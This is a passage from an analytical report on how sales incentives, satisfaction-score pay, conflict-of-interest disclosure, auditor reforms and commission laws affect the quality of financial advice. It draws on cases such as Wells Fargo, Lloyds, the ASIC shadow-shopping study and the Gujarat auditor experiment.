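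Scorecards seem to account for much of this pressure. Nearly all respondents received regular updates on their performance, and 56% agreed that these put significant pressure on them to sell more. At each bank, most respondents said that scorecards compared them with their colleagues. One said managers named people in meetings for not selling a particular type of product. Across the five banks, 44% agreed that staff feared losing their jobs over missed targets.

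A quarter of respondents said that clients were at least sometimes recommended products or services not in their interests, and 5% said this happened often or always. These figures do not measure the share of recommendations that were bad, since several respondents could have had the same colleague in mind. Participation was voluntary, so people with complaints may have been more willing to answer. Most respondents (60%) disagreed that they were under heavy pressure to sell things that clients might not need.

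Respondents who felt more pressure were more likely to report bad recommendations. Pressure may have caused the bad advice, but employees who dislike their jobs may report more pressure and more bad advice. Some of the bad advice was probably an honest mistake. 23% of respondents chose the wrong definition of the management expense ratio, the yearly charge on the funds they sold.

### The features that recur

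| | Wells Fargo | Lloyds | Five Canadian banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Scorecards updated daily | Advisers could see their sales daily | Nearly all staff received regular updates |
| Competition | Daily and monthly rankings | Prizes for top sellers | Most staff saw comparisons with colleagues |
| Missing the target | Poor reviews, and sometimes dismissal | Salary cuts of 23% or more | 44% agreed that there was a fear of job loss |
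| Variable pay | For example, $800 a quarter for 13 sales a day (2012) | Individual bonuses averaging 18% of salary at Lloyds TSB | 10% of total pay on average |

Banks in all three countries tracked sales closely, encouraged comparison between colleagues and made staff fear for their income or their jobs. Bonus sizes varied much more. A regulator who limited bonuses but let managers dismiss staff for missing a quota could therefore leave most of the pressure in place. At Wells Fargo and Lloyds, supervisors' pay also depended on sales, so the people best placed to notice bad sales had a reason to overlook them.

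Features that recur across investigations are only weak evidence of a cause, because investigators choose cases in which something seems to have gone wrong. Suppose 20 banks set similar quotas and three of them have scandals. An investigator who studies those three will find quotas at all of them, but would also have found quotas at the other 17. Measuring how much quotas raise the risk would require comparing how often banks with and without quotas mistreat customers.

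In 2012 the UK regulator reviewed incentives across the retail market and found poor practices at several firms, including some of the country's largest financial institutions. According to the FCA, the regulator referred only Lloyds for enforcement. The other firms may have harmed fewer customers or had better controls, but the penalty against Lloyds does not show whether they did.

The Canadian survey is less selective, because it covered five large banks and found few differences between them. But the regulators launched it after a public report of high-pressure selling, and it included no banks without sales targets. The New England experiment is better evidence that rewarding volume lowers standards, because the bank changed the pay of only some of its loan officers. The investigations add detail about how staff cheat and why managers fail to stop them.

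### What Wells Fargo changed

Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches on October 1, 2016. It made basic salary a larger share of pay and based the remaining incentives on customer service and on keeping customers for longer. The new incentives rewarded staff less for getting customers to agree to products and more for satisfying them, although staff had also learned to fake customer satisfaction.

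The bank began emailing customers soon after opening an account in their name to confirm that they had authorised it. This checks authorisation more directly than counting the accounts with money in them, but it works only if the bank has the customer's real email address. The bank also hired mystery shoppers and planned 15,000 to 20,000 branch visits a year. It moved about 5,200 risk staff out of the business units they were supposed to monitor, so they no longer reported to the people whose sales they might question. The board dismissed five senior executives, and executives lost more than $180 million in pay.

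The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a banking supervisor, took its own action against Wells Fargo in 2018, barring the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. It lifted this cap in June 2025, after outside assessments and a review of its own (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the 2018 action on March 5, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

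That left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). National Mortgage News counted one remaining public enforcement action in *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, perhaps because it included other kinds of order. The Federal Reserve's conditions concerned how the bank manages risk, so meeting them does not show that customers now buy only what they need.

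## Customer satisfaction scores as a measure and as pay

After Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals, it based part of its branch incentives on customer service. Many employers base incentives on customer surveys or star ratings, and these scores are the closest human equivalent of the thumbs-up data used to train language models. Unlike a commission, a satisfaction score can reward advice not to buy. But that helps clients only if high scores usually reflect good service, and still do once someone's pay or standing depends on them.

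Suppose 70 of an adviser's 100 clients say they are satisfied. He could raise his score to 80% by giving better advice to ten of the others. He could also please those ten with worse advice, such as telling them they can retire at sixty when they cannot. Or he could influence who answers the survey and what they say, as some Wells Fargo staff did with false phone numbers. His employer would see about the same score in each case.

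### Satisfied clients with poor advice

In 2012 ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, published a "shadow shopping" study that compared clients' opinions of retirement advice with expert grades. Unlike the mystery shoppers in Boston and India, the 64 participants were real clients who had looked for advice on their own initiative and chosen their own advisers. At least two analysts reviewed each client's advice, according to *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by ASIC and the Dutch regulator, AFM. Twelve experts, including industry representatives, oversaw the grading.

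The analysts graded 3% of the advice as good, 58% as adequate and 39% as poor. InvestSMART reported that 86% of the clients called their advice good and 5% called it poor.

Part of this gap may exist because clients call advice "good" that an analyst would call adequate. But that cannot explain the disagreement about poor advice, which ASIC defined as advice without the reasonable basis that the law required. The analysts rated the advice as poor in 25 cases. Only about nine clients did not call their advice good, so at least 16 of the 25 who received poor advice must have called it good.

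Many of the faults were omissions, which are hard for a client to notice. Some advisers left out the client's debts, or recommended a new product without mentioning what the client would lose by giving up the old one. In about 44% of the written plans, advisers did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement.

ASIC also interviewed each client for an hour. According to Professional Planner's *Consumers can't tell good advice from bad* (2012), clients judged advisers by how trustworthy they seemed and whether they asked what sounded like the right questions, and there were signs that the clients had not read their written advice properly. The article warns that a firm may be misled if it judges its advice by surveying its own clients.

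Good advice can lower a satisfaction score. In the speech *ASIC's financial adviser work for 2012–13*, Kell (2012), one of the regulator's commissioners, said that some clients who received better advice rated it lower than others rated poor advice. Their advisers had told them that their goals were unrealistic and that they needed to save more, control their debts or work for longer. An adviser paid on satisfaction would have a reason to avoid saying this, so satisfaction pay can reward catering to clients, as commissions can. Kell did not say how many clients this applied to, and it may have been only a few in a sample of 64.

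*Disclosure* also cites Dutch research that found no relation between customers' online ratings of mortgage advisers and ratings from a bank that worked with the advisers. This is weaker evidence, because the bank may have cared about things that did not matter to customers, such as tidy paperwork.

### Popular teachers and later results

It takes decades to find out whether retirement advice was good, but only a year or two to find out whether a calculus course was, because students move on to subjects that depend on it. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used students' performance in those later subjects to check student evaluations at the US Air Force Academy.

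The academy assigns students to professors at random, so popular professors cannot attract the best students. All calculus professors teach the same syllabus and give the same exams. They divide the marking by question, so a professor can do little to raise his own students' grades by marking generously. Every student must then take further mathematics and engineering courses, again with randomly assigned professors.

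Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in the later courses. They then ranked the professors on both measures and on their evaluations. In the table, 1 means that two rankings are identical and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and results in calculus | 0.36 |
| Evaluations and results in later courses | −0.31 |
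| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

Students tended to give higher ratings to professors who helped them do well in calculus, and lower ratings to those who prepared them well for later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth on evaluations and seventh on calculus results.

All the professors saw the exam in advance. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught closely to it, while senior ones taught the subject more broadly. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, but it fits their finding that students of senior professors did worse in calculus and better in later courses. These results could arise without manipulation, because a less experienced professor who sincerely believes in drilling students for the exam would get the same high ratings as one who does it to be popular.

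Having a professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's results by only about 5% of a standard deviation, in calculus or in later courses. The negative link between the two sets of results (−0.68) is also less certain than it looks, because a more direct estimate of it was not statistically significant. The evidence about evaluations is more consistent, since scores on all six survey questions that Carrell and West report rose with calculus results and fell as results in later courses improved.

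Fay and Kozehgaran (2025), in *Learning from Service Experience Ratings*, reach a similar conclusion about retailers. Surveys help a retailer monitor its employees' effort, but relying on them too heavily can lead it to overlook the quality that matters most to customers in the long run. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem, and the survey score here corresponds to the task that the employer can measure.

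### When a low rating hurts someone

Customers who can judge the work may still not report what they think. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and graphic design. Between 2007 and 2016, employers' average rating of freelancers rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars out of five, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

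To check whether ratings had risen because the freelancers got better, the researchers trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the employer's written comments, then applied it to later reviews. If comments like "finished on time, would hire again" came with four stars in the early years and nearly five later, employers had lowered their standards. Lower standards explained more than half of the rise in ratings over six years. The rest looks like real improvement, but that may be an overestimate, since employers' comments could have become kinder too. The published version of *Reputation Inflation* (2022) reports rising ratings in five online marketplaces and attributes much of the increase in this marketplace to lower standards.

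The website also began asking employers for a private opinion, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28% publicly gave four stars or more.

The website revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so freelancers could not retaliate with a bad rating. But they could complain, and some employers did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. In a survey, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to rate more favourably.

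This kindness makes ratings rise over time. Four stars was slightly above average in 2007, but by 2014–2016 only about 9% of jobs received four stars or less, so a four-star rating made a freelancer look like one of the worst. Employers who were mildly disappointed but did not want to do that much harm would give five stars, which made four look even worse.

A later change in the website's policy tested this explanation. After collecting private scores for ten months, the website began showing them to future employers, in batches that usually hid who had given which score. Private scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed, so employers seem to have given higher scores without being more satisfied. At that rate, the average would have reached the maximum in about seven years.

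The change also gave freelancers a new reason to please their employers, but the comments show little sign that their work improved. But freelancers already had public ratings to protect, so the extra incentive may have been small. The researchers conclude that ratings tend to be less informative when they matter more to the person rated. They expect this effect to be weaker in less personal settings, and suggest this is one reason ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out.

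### Car dealers and perfect scores

Car manufacturers survey buyers about the dealership, and many pay large bonuses only for perfect scores, according to TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007). A score can also affect a salesperson's job and the dealership's supply of popular models, as Edmunds' *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* explains.

One salesperson told Consumerist (*Car Dealerships Still Don't Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work*, 2015) that a rating of 8 out of 10 for the dealership's snacks could cost the salesperson $100 of a $150 commission. With a 30% chance of an imperfect score, the salesperson would lose an average of $30 per sale. A $15 gift that reduced the chance to 10% would save an average of $20, so it would pay for itself without any improvement in service.

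TrueDelta describes salespeople offering free oil changes, tanks of petrol and restaurant vouchers to customers who fill in the survey in the sales manager's office. The surveys are usually not anonymous, and at least one customer who gave poor scores later heard that the dealer no longer wanted their business. In a survey reported by the blog The Mags Report (2007), 9% of respondents said that staff had begged for perfect scores, 9% that staff had said they would get no bonus without them, and 2% that staff had offered a gift.

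Staff can also choose whom to ask. In *Dangers of Linking Pay to Customer Feedback*, Markey recalls a cashier who told only some of the customers at her register that she would get an award if they mentioned her by name. A cashier can raise her score without lying by asking only cheerful customers.

It is not always obvious when this becomes manipulation. Quirk's, a market research publication, places dealers' methods on a continuum from good customer service to plain dishonesty, with many in between. A salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a nine will cost him his bonus has not misled her, but her answer now depends partly on how sorry she feels for him, so it is a worse measure of how he treated her.

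A dealership insider recalls in Auto Dealer Today that manufacturers added survey questions to detect coaching, and The Mags Report describes General Motors throwing out surveys it considered fraudulent. These accounts come mainly from journalists, consultants and people in the trade, and they don't compare dealers paid on scores with similar dealers who aren't. They are good evidence of how staff influence surveys, but we can't reliably estimate from them how much that influence changes a typical score.

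### When ratings track quality

The Air Force Academy study also contains some of the best evidence in favour of ratings. Professors with higher evaluations helped students do better on the calculus exam, and random assignment and shared marking rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. Students could see how well they were following the course, and their ratings reflected it. But Carrell and West did not vary whether evaluations affected a professor's career. Their study therefore shows that ratings can track quality that people notice quickly, but it doesn't show that rewarding high ratings improves that quality.

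In theory, paying employees for high satisfaction scores can help. *Customer Satisfaction Incentives*, a paper in marketing science, considers employees who care less about the future than their employer does. Suppose a shop assistant plans to leave at the end of the year. If she pressures a customer, he spends $100 today and never returns. If she is patient, he spends $80 today and another $50 next year. A commission on this year's sales rewards her for pressuring him, but a satisfaction bonus rewards her now for the customer's likely return. The argument works because the customer can tell immediately that she is pressuring him.

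A rating is most informative when customers have already experienced the quality that matters. Hotel guests know by morning whether the room was quiet. When the quality becomes clear only later, an employer can sometimes delay the survey. For example, a college could survey students again after they have taken the next course.

Customers also need to feel free to give a low score. Private ratings helped on the freelancing website, but only until they began to affect freelancers' prospects. An employer could use individual ratings to find problems without tying them to pay, but employees would then have less incentive to fix those problems.

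Finally, the person being rated should not control who answers or watch them answer. An outside firm that contacts a random sample of customers directly can prevent much of this. It cannot stop a salesperson from pleading with every customer in advance for a high score, and it does not help a client who is sincerely pleased with bad advice.

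## Controlled experiments on disclosure and auditing

Surveys don't protect clients who are pleased with bad advice, so regulators often try to warn clients by making advisers disclose what they stand to gain. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes some such disclosure. In Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, disclosure helps by making naive clients wary. In experiments, clients do become warier, but often not enough to leave them better off. Disclosing a product's price has worked better, at least for loans.

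### Advice about jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins with the help of an adviser. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the procedure. Each of the 147 students played either an adviser or a client for six rounds, one of which counted for pay. A round went as follows:

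1. The adviser examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
2. The client read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote an estimate.
3. The client earned up to $5 for accuracy, and nothing if the estimate was more than $5 out.
4. Advisers without a conflict earned money on the same scale as their clients. Advisers with a conflict earned more the further the client's estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50.
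5. The adviser also recorded a private estimate, with a small bonus for accuracy.

In one of the two groups with a conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the client how the adviser earned money. The jars held an average of $18.16.

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
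| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested values $3.32 higher than they privately believed. Disclosure more than doubled this exaggeration, to $7.10. Clients who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. These clients made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, while their advisers earned about a quarter more. The increase in errors was statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

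In the coin task, even advisers without a conflict undervalued the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident, and a client who adjusted it downward could end up further away. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated what four houses near the university had sold for. Advisers had better information about the houses, and each client kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers suggested an average of about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one, and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin task.

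### Why a warning can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. One is strategic. An adviser who wants his client to guess $20, and expects her to take off $4 after reading the warning, will suggest $24. The other, which they call moral licensing, is that he feels less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. They report further experiments on both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

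Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were also warned that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

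A client who learns that her adviser earns a commission on annuities knows which way his advice may lean but not by how much, so even if she can set the number aside, she does not know how far to adjust. She may also see the disclosure as a reason to trust him. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more, though less so when they thought about it carefully.

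### Pressure to say yes

A client can see that advice is bad and still follow it. For *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran six experiments in which strangers advised each other on a choice between two lotteries, each decided by a die roll. In the first experiment, the better lottery's top prize was a $20 voucher, while the worse one offered mostly chocolate bars and $5 gift cards. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred the better one. Clients saw both lists of prizes, so they could judge for themselves which lottery was better.

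Advisers with a conflict of interest could play a lottery themselves only if their client chose the worse of two lotteries. Some had to disclose this on the advice form they handed to the client, who then chose in front of them. When advisers had no conflict, 7% of clients chose the worse lottery. This rose to 42% when advisers had a conflict but did not disclose it, and to 76% when they disclosed it.

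Disclosure made clients trust the advice less, as regulators would hope. But clients also felt more uncomfortable refusing it and were less pleased with what they chose. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, whom people may cross the street to avoid but find hard to refuse face to face. Once the client knows that her adviser gains if she says yes, and he knows that she knows, his disclosure becomes a request for a favour. A car salesman makes a similar request when he tells a customer that anything less than a perfect score will cost him his bonus.

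The first experiment also produced some evidence of moral licensing. Advisers whose clients took the worse lottery could then pick either lottery for themselves. Among those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% picked the better one, compared with 33% of those who had not. Advisers who had not disclosed may have picked the worse lottery to convince themselves that their advice was sound. The difference between the groups was smaller in the next experiment and not statistically significant.

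Later experiments changed how clients learned about the conflict and where they made their choice.

| How the client learned of the conflict and chose | Chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| *Fourth experiment* | |
| From the adviser in person | 77% |
| From a written note that the adviser knew about | 60% |
| From a written note that the adviser did not know about | 43% |
| *Fifth experiment (the adviser disclosed in person)* | |
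| Chose in front of the adviser | 71% |
| The same clients, free to change their minds once he had left | 41% |
| Other clients, who chose only after he had left | 42% |

These changes helped a good deal, and a regulator could copy them by sending disclosures separately and giving clients time to decide at home. But among clients who chose in private, only 12% picked the worse lottery when nobody had disclosed the conflict, so some of the pressure remained after the meeting. Because the fourth experiment had no group without disclosure, it can show that a note does less harm than a personal disclosure, but not that a note is better than no disclosure.

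The prizes in these experiments were small. Sah and colleagues raised the top prize to $50 in their second experiment, and disclosure increased the share choosing the worse lottery from 30% to 75%. But it is much easier to give up a chance of a $50 voucher to avoid an awkward moment than to give up thousands of dollars of retirement savings. Other studies that raised the stakes in such games had mixed results. On the other hand, real advisers have more to gain and often know their clients for years, which could make them harder to refuse. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain add that clients worry that turning down advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation. Three of their four experiments used imagined medical scenarios, but the other was a field experiment with money at stake for both sides.

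### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

Disclosure has reduced bias in some experiments. Sah and colleagues cite Church and Kuang (2009), who found this when sanctions were available, and Koch and Schmidt (2010), who found it when the same adviser and client dealt with each other repeatedly and reputation mattered. Both results fit the theory that advisers behave better when bad advice can hurt them.

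Repeated dealings do not by themselves stop advisers from exaggerating. In the house-price experiment, clients kept one adviser for four rounds and learned some of the true prices along the way, yet advisers who disclosed a conflict exaggerated most in every round. Those clients could not switch advisers, however. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect. They also warn that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

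Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Clients in that position know to ignore the adviser. The Canadian advisers who bought the same expensive funds for themselves were sincere, so a penalty for lying would not have affected them.

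Disclosure might also work by changing which conflicts advisers accept. If clients can easily get a second opinion and prefer advisers with nothing to disclose, an adviser has a reason to give up his commissions. But he may instead switch to selling products that the rule does not cover, as Indian insurance agents did.

### Mistaking a broker's pay for the price of a loan

Disclosing an adviser's pay can mislead people even when no adviser is present. In 2002 the US housing department proposed requiring mortgage brokers to tell borrowers about payments they received from lenders, including payments for arranging loans at higher interest rates. The department feared that brokers were keeping this money instead of using it to reduce borrowers' fees. Lenders who dealt directly with borrowers would not have to disclose anything similar, even if they earned just as much.

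Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the idea for the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two imaginary loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, without saying which was which. A randomly chosen group saw a form that disclosed the broker's payment, and the rest saw the same costs without that disclosure.

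When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of customers without the disclosure identified it correctly, compared with 63–72% of those with the disclosure, depending on the wording. The share who said they would choose the more expensive loan rose from at most 3% without the disclosure to between 16% and 27% with it. When the two loans cost the same, nearly everyone without the disclosure recognized this, but only about half of those with the disclosure did. Most who wrongly thought one loan was cheaper picked the direct lender's.

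A likely explanation is that customers treated the payment to the broker as an extra charge. Suppose the broker's loan has fees of $3,000 and the lender's has fees of $3,500, at the same interest rate. If the broker's form also lists a $2,000 payment from the lender, a customer who adds the two figures will think the broker's loan costs $5,000.

The customers in this experiment had little else to read, so they were more likely to notice the disclosure than someone with a full set of mortgage papers. They also chose between imaginary loans. Because only one of the two loans carried a disclosure, the experiment cannot show what would happen if brokers and lenders both had to reveal what they earned.

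The same researchers got a much better result by explaining the loan itself. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), they interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers and tested cost disclosure forms on more than 800 others. The FTC reported that better forms significantly helped customers recognise what a loan would cost.

### Making prices easier to compare

A disclosed price is easier to interpret than a disclosed conflict of interest, because a borrower who learns that one loan costs $200 more than another does not have to guess at anyone's motives. But she has to find the figure first, and lenders often design the forms. In Peru, where the law already required a summary sheet, one institution printed the yearly cost of a loan in the top left corner and another put it in the tenth row.

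*Information Disclosure and Demand Elasticity of Financial Products* (Giné, Martínez Cuellar and Mazer, 2017) tested a standard summary of loans and savings accounts on about 1,700 mostly low-income people in Mexico and Peru. Participants received a description of what they needed and chose the best of five or ten products, with a reward for choosing well. In some rounds they used banks' actual marketing brochures, and in others they used a short summary that put the same items in the same places for every product.

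Participants chose the cheapest loan 42% of the time with brochures and 65% of the time with the summary. Giné and colleagues also calculated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1%. It was −1.04 with brochures and −3.19 with the summary. A lender who raised the cost of a loan by 10% would therefore lose roughly 10% of its borrowers in a market with brochures but about 32% in one with standard summaries, so hiding a high price behind a confusing brochure would be less profitable.

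The summary helped people with little financial knowledge the most. When participants used brochures, those who could answer a basic question about interest were 58% more sensitive to loan prices than those who could not. When they used the summary, the difference was only 7%. This is useful because several audits found that clients who seemed to know less got worse advice.

The summary barely helped people choose savings accounts. The share of participants who chose the best account rose only from 32% to 34%, and the price elasticity stayed close to zero. The failure was concentrated in Mexico, where the summary left out the account's total yield, so people may have lacked the most useful number. They may also have cared more about other features.

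Participants had ten minutes for each choice and earned money for paying attention, but outside the laboratory many people ignore good information. Giné and colleagues cite an experiment in which Adams and colleagues (2016) told people with low-interest savings accounts about better ones and gave some of them an easy form for switching. About 90% did nothing. Two laboratory studies of investment funds also found that presenting fees more clearly had little effect on which funds people chose, which is discouraging for financial advice. Firms can also respond to disclosure rules. After Mexico changed its rules for private pensions, companies altered their fees in ways that undermined the reform.

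### Auditors whom the client does not choose

Disclosure doesn't change the adviser's reward. Sah and colleagues conclude that policymakers should focus less on disclosing conflicts of interest and more on reducing them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat reduced these conflicts for pollution auditors.

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. The auditor's reward therefore depended on the approval of a customer who often wanted a false report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

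In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories over two years.

| Part of the reform | What changed | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The researchers gave each factory a randomly chosen auditor | The factory cannot shop around for a lenient one |
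| Pay | The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund | The fee covers real measurements and does not depend on pleasing the factory |
| Checks | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits | The auditor may get caught |
| Accuracy bonus (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Telling the truth pays more |

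To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had the engineers repeat readings at some of the unreformed factories. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

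The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories under the reform than at the others. The reform therefore did not work just by attracting more honest firms.

Factories under the reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, mainly because they released cleaner water. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

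The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the treatment group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing a better audit. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. An assigned auditor will still skip measurements if the fee does not cover their cost.

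Reported pollution at the reformed factories fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. There was no similar jump at the other factories. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else may have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the checks also improved accuracy. At unreformed factories, auditors who had recently been checked reported more accurately, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there as well. A recent check made no such difference at reformed factories, where auditors had faced regular checks for nearly two years.

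Duflo and colleagues put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

Financial advice is harder to check than factory pollution, because an engineer can repeat a pollution reading within a couple of weeks, but nobody can measure that quickly whether an annuity suits a client. When Lloyds reviewed its riskiest advisers' sales, its estimate of how many were unsuitable depended heavily on whether it had spoken to the customers. Assigning advisers at random could also do harm, because clients who recognised bad advice could not leave their adviser.

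The reform may be easier to apply to the people who check advisers than to advisers themselves. At Lloyds, for example, supervisors had a stake in the sales they were meant to check. A bank could instead pay outside reviewers a fixed fee, let a regulator assign them, and have someone else repeat a fifth of their reviews. The Gujarat results make this worth testing, but they cannot show how accurate such reviewers would be when working from a client's file.

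## Changes in the law on commissions and advisers' duties

The Gujarat researchers could assign auditors at random, but governments rarely choose at random whom a law will affect. Most laws apply only to certain products or places, or from a certain date, so economists can compare sales that a law covers with similar sales that it does not.

### How a rule becomes a natural experiment

Suppose one state bans commissions on annuities, and the average yearly charge on annuities sold there falls from 3% to 2%. In a neighbouring state with no ban, it falls from 3% to 2.7% over the same period. Charges in the first state would probably have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points anyway, so the ban seems to account for the other 0.7. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that charges in the two states would have moved in parallel without the ban. Researchers can't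 observe that, but they can check whether charges moved in parallel before the ban.

The estimate will also be wrong if the ban affects the neighbouring state, for example because advisers move their business there. If the ban covers only annuities, advisers can switch to selling life insurance that still pays commission. The annuity records will then look encouraging even if clients are no better off, so evaluators also need to check what clients bought instead.

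### Disclosing the commission on one product

On July 1, 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked insurance plans (ULIPs). A ULIP resembles whole-life insurance, except that the savings go into shares. Agents already had to state a ULIP's total charges under a rule from earlier that year, so the only new information for clients was how much of those charges went to the agent.

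Anagol and colleagues sent mystery shoppers to agents just before and after the change. Each shopper began by asking about ULIPs. Before July, agents recommended a ULIP in 80–90% of visits. Immediately afterwards, the share dropped to between 40% and 65%, depending on the week. The researchers estimated the drop at 19 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the shopper, the meeting place and the type of insurer.

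The advice did not improve, as agents were no more likely than before to recommend term insurance, the cheaper and more suitable product. Some switched to recommending whole-life policies, which paid high commissions that agents did not have to disclose. Recommendations of whole-life policies rose by about 17 percentage points, almost as much as recommendations of ULIPs fell. The premiums and the amount of cover that agents suggested did not change significantly.

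A randomly chosen half of the shoppers asked what commission they would be paying. Asking made no detectable difference, before or after the rule. In laboratory experiments, disclosure affects the outcome largely through how clients respond to it. The agents who switched to whole-life policies avoided the disclosure, so their clients had nothing to respond to.

The comparison is less secure than a randomised one because the rule applied to every agent from the same day. Shoppers also met more agents from the state-owned insurer after the change. But ULIP recommendations fell sharply even among agents for state-owned insurers, and the timing of the drop matches the rule. Among agents for private insurers, the estimated fall was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

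If the regulator had required disclosure on every policy, agents could not have escaped it by switching products, but the experiment does not show how they would have behaved. Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure requirements should be consistent across products that can substitute for one another.

### Banning commissions

India had already tried a stricter rule for mutual funds. In August 2009 the stock market regulator banned entry loads, charges on new investments that funds had mainly used to pay brokers. The ban did not cover ULIPs, although these also put clients' money into shares, so anyone who could sell both now had a reason to recommend a ULIP instead of a fund. The regulator complained that ULIPs escaped the rules for similar investments, and the insurance regulator responded with the disclosure requirement of July 2010. Agents then had a reason to sell whole-life policies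 instead. These events are consistent with sellers moving to products that the latest rule does not cover, but they do not show how many sales moved after the 2009 ban.

The UK's ban covered more products. Under the Retail Distribution Review, which took effect at the end of 2012, advisers could no longer accept commission from product makers for new advice on retail investments and had to agree a charge with the client instead. Europe Economics's *Post Implementation Review* for the FCA (2014) found that sales fell for products that had paid higher commissions and rose for those that had paid little or none. Steering caused by commissions would produce this pattern. However, the reform covered all advisers at once and also raised the qualifications they needed, so better training may explain part of the change.

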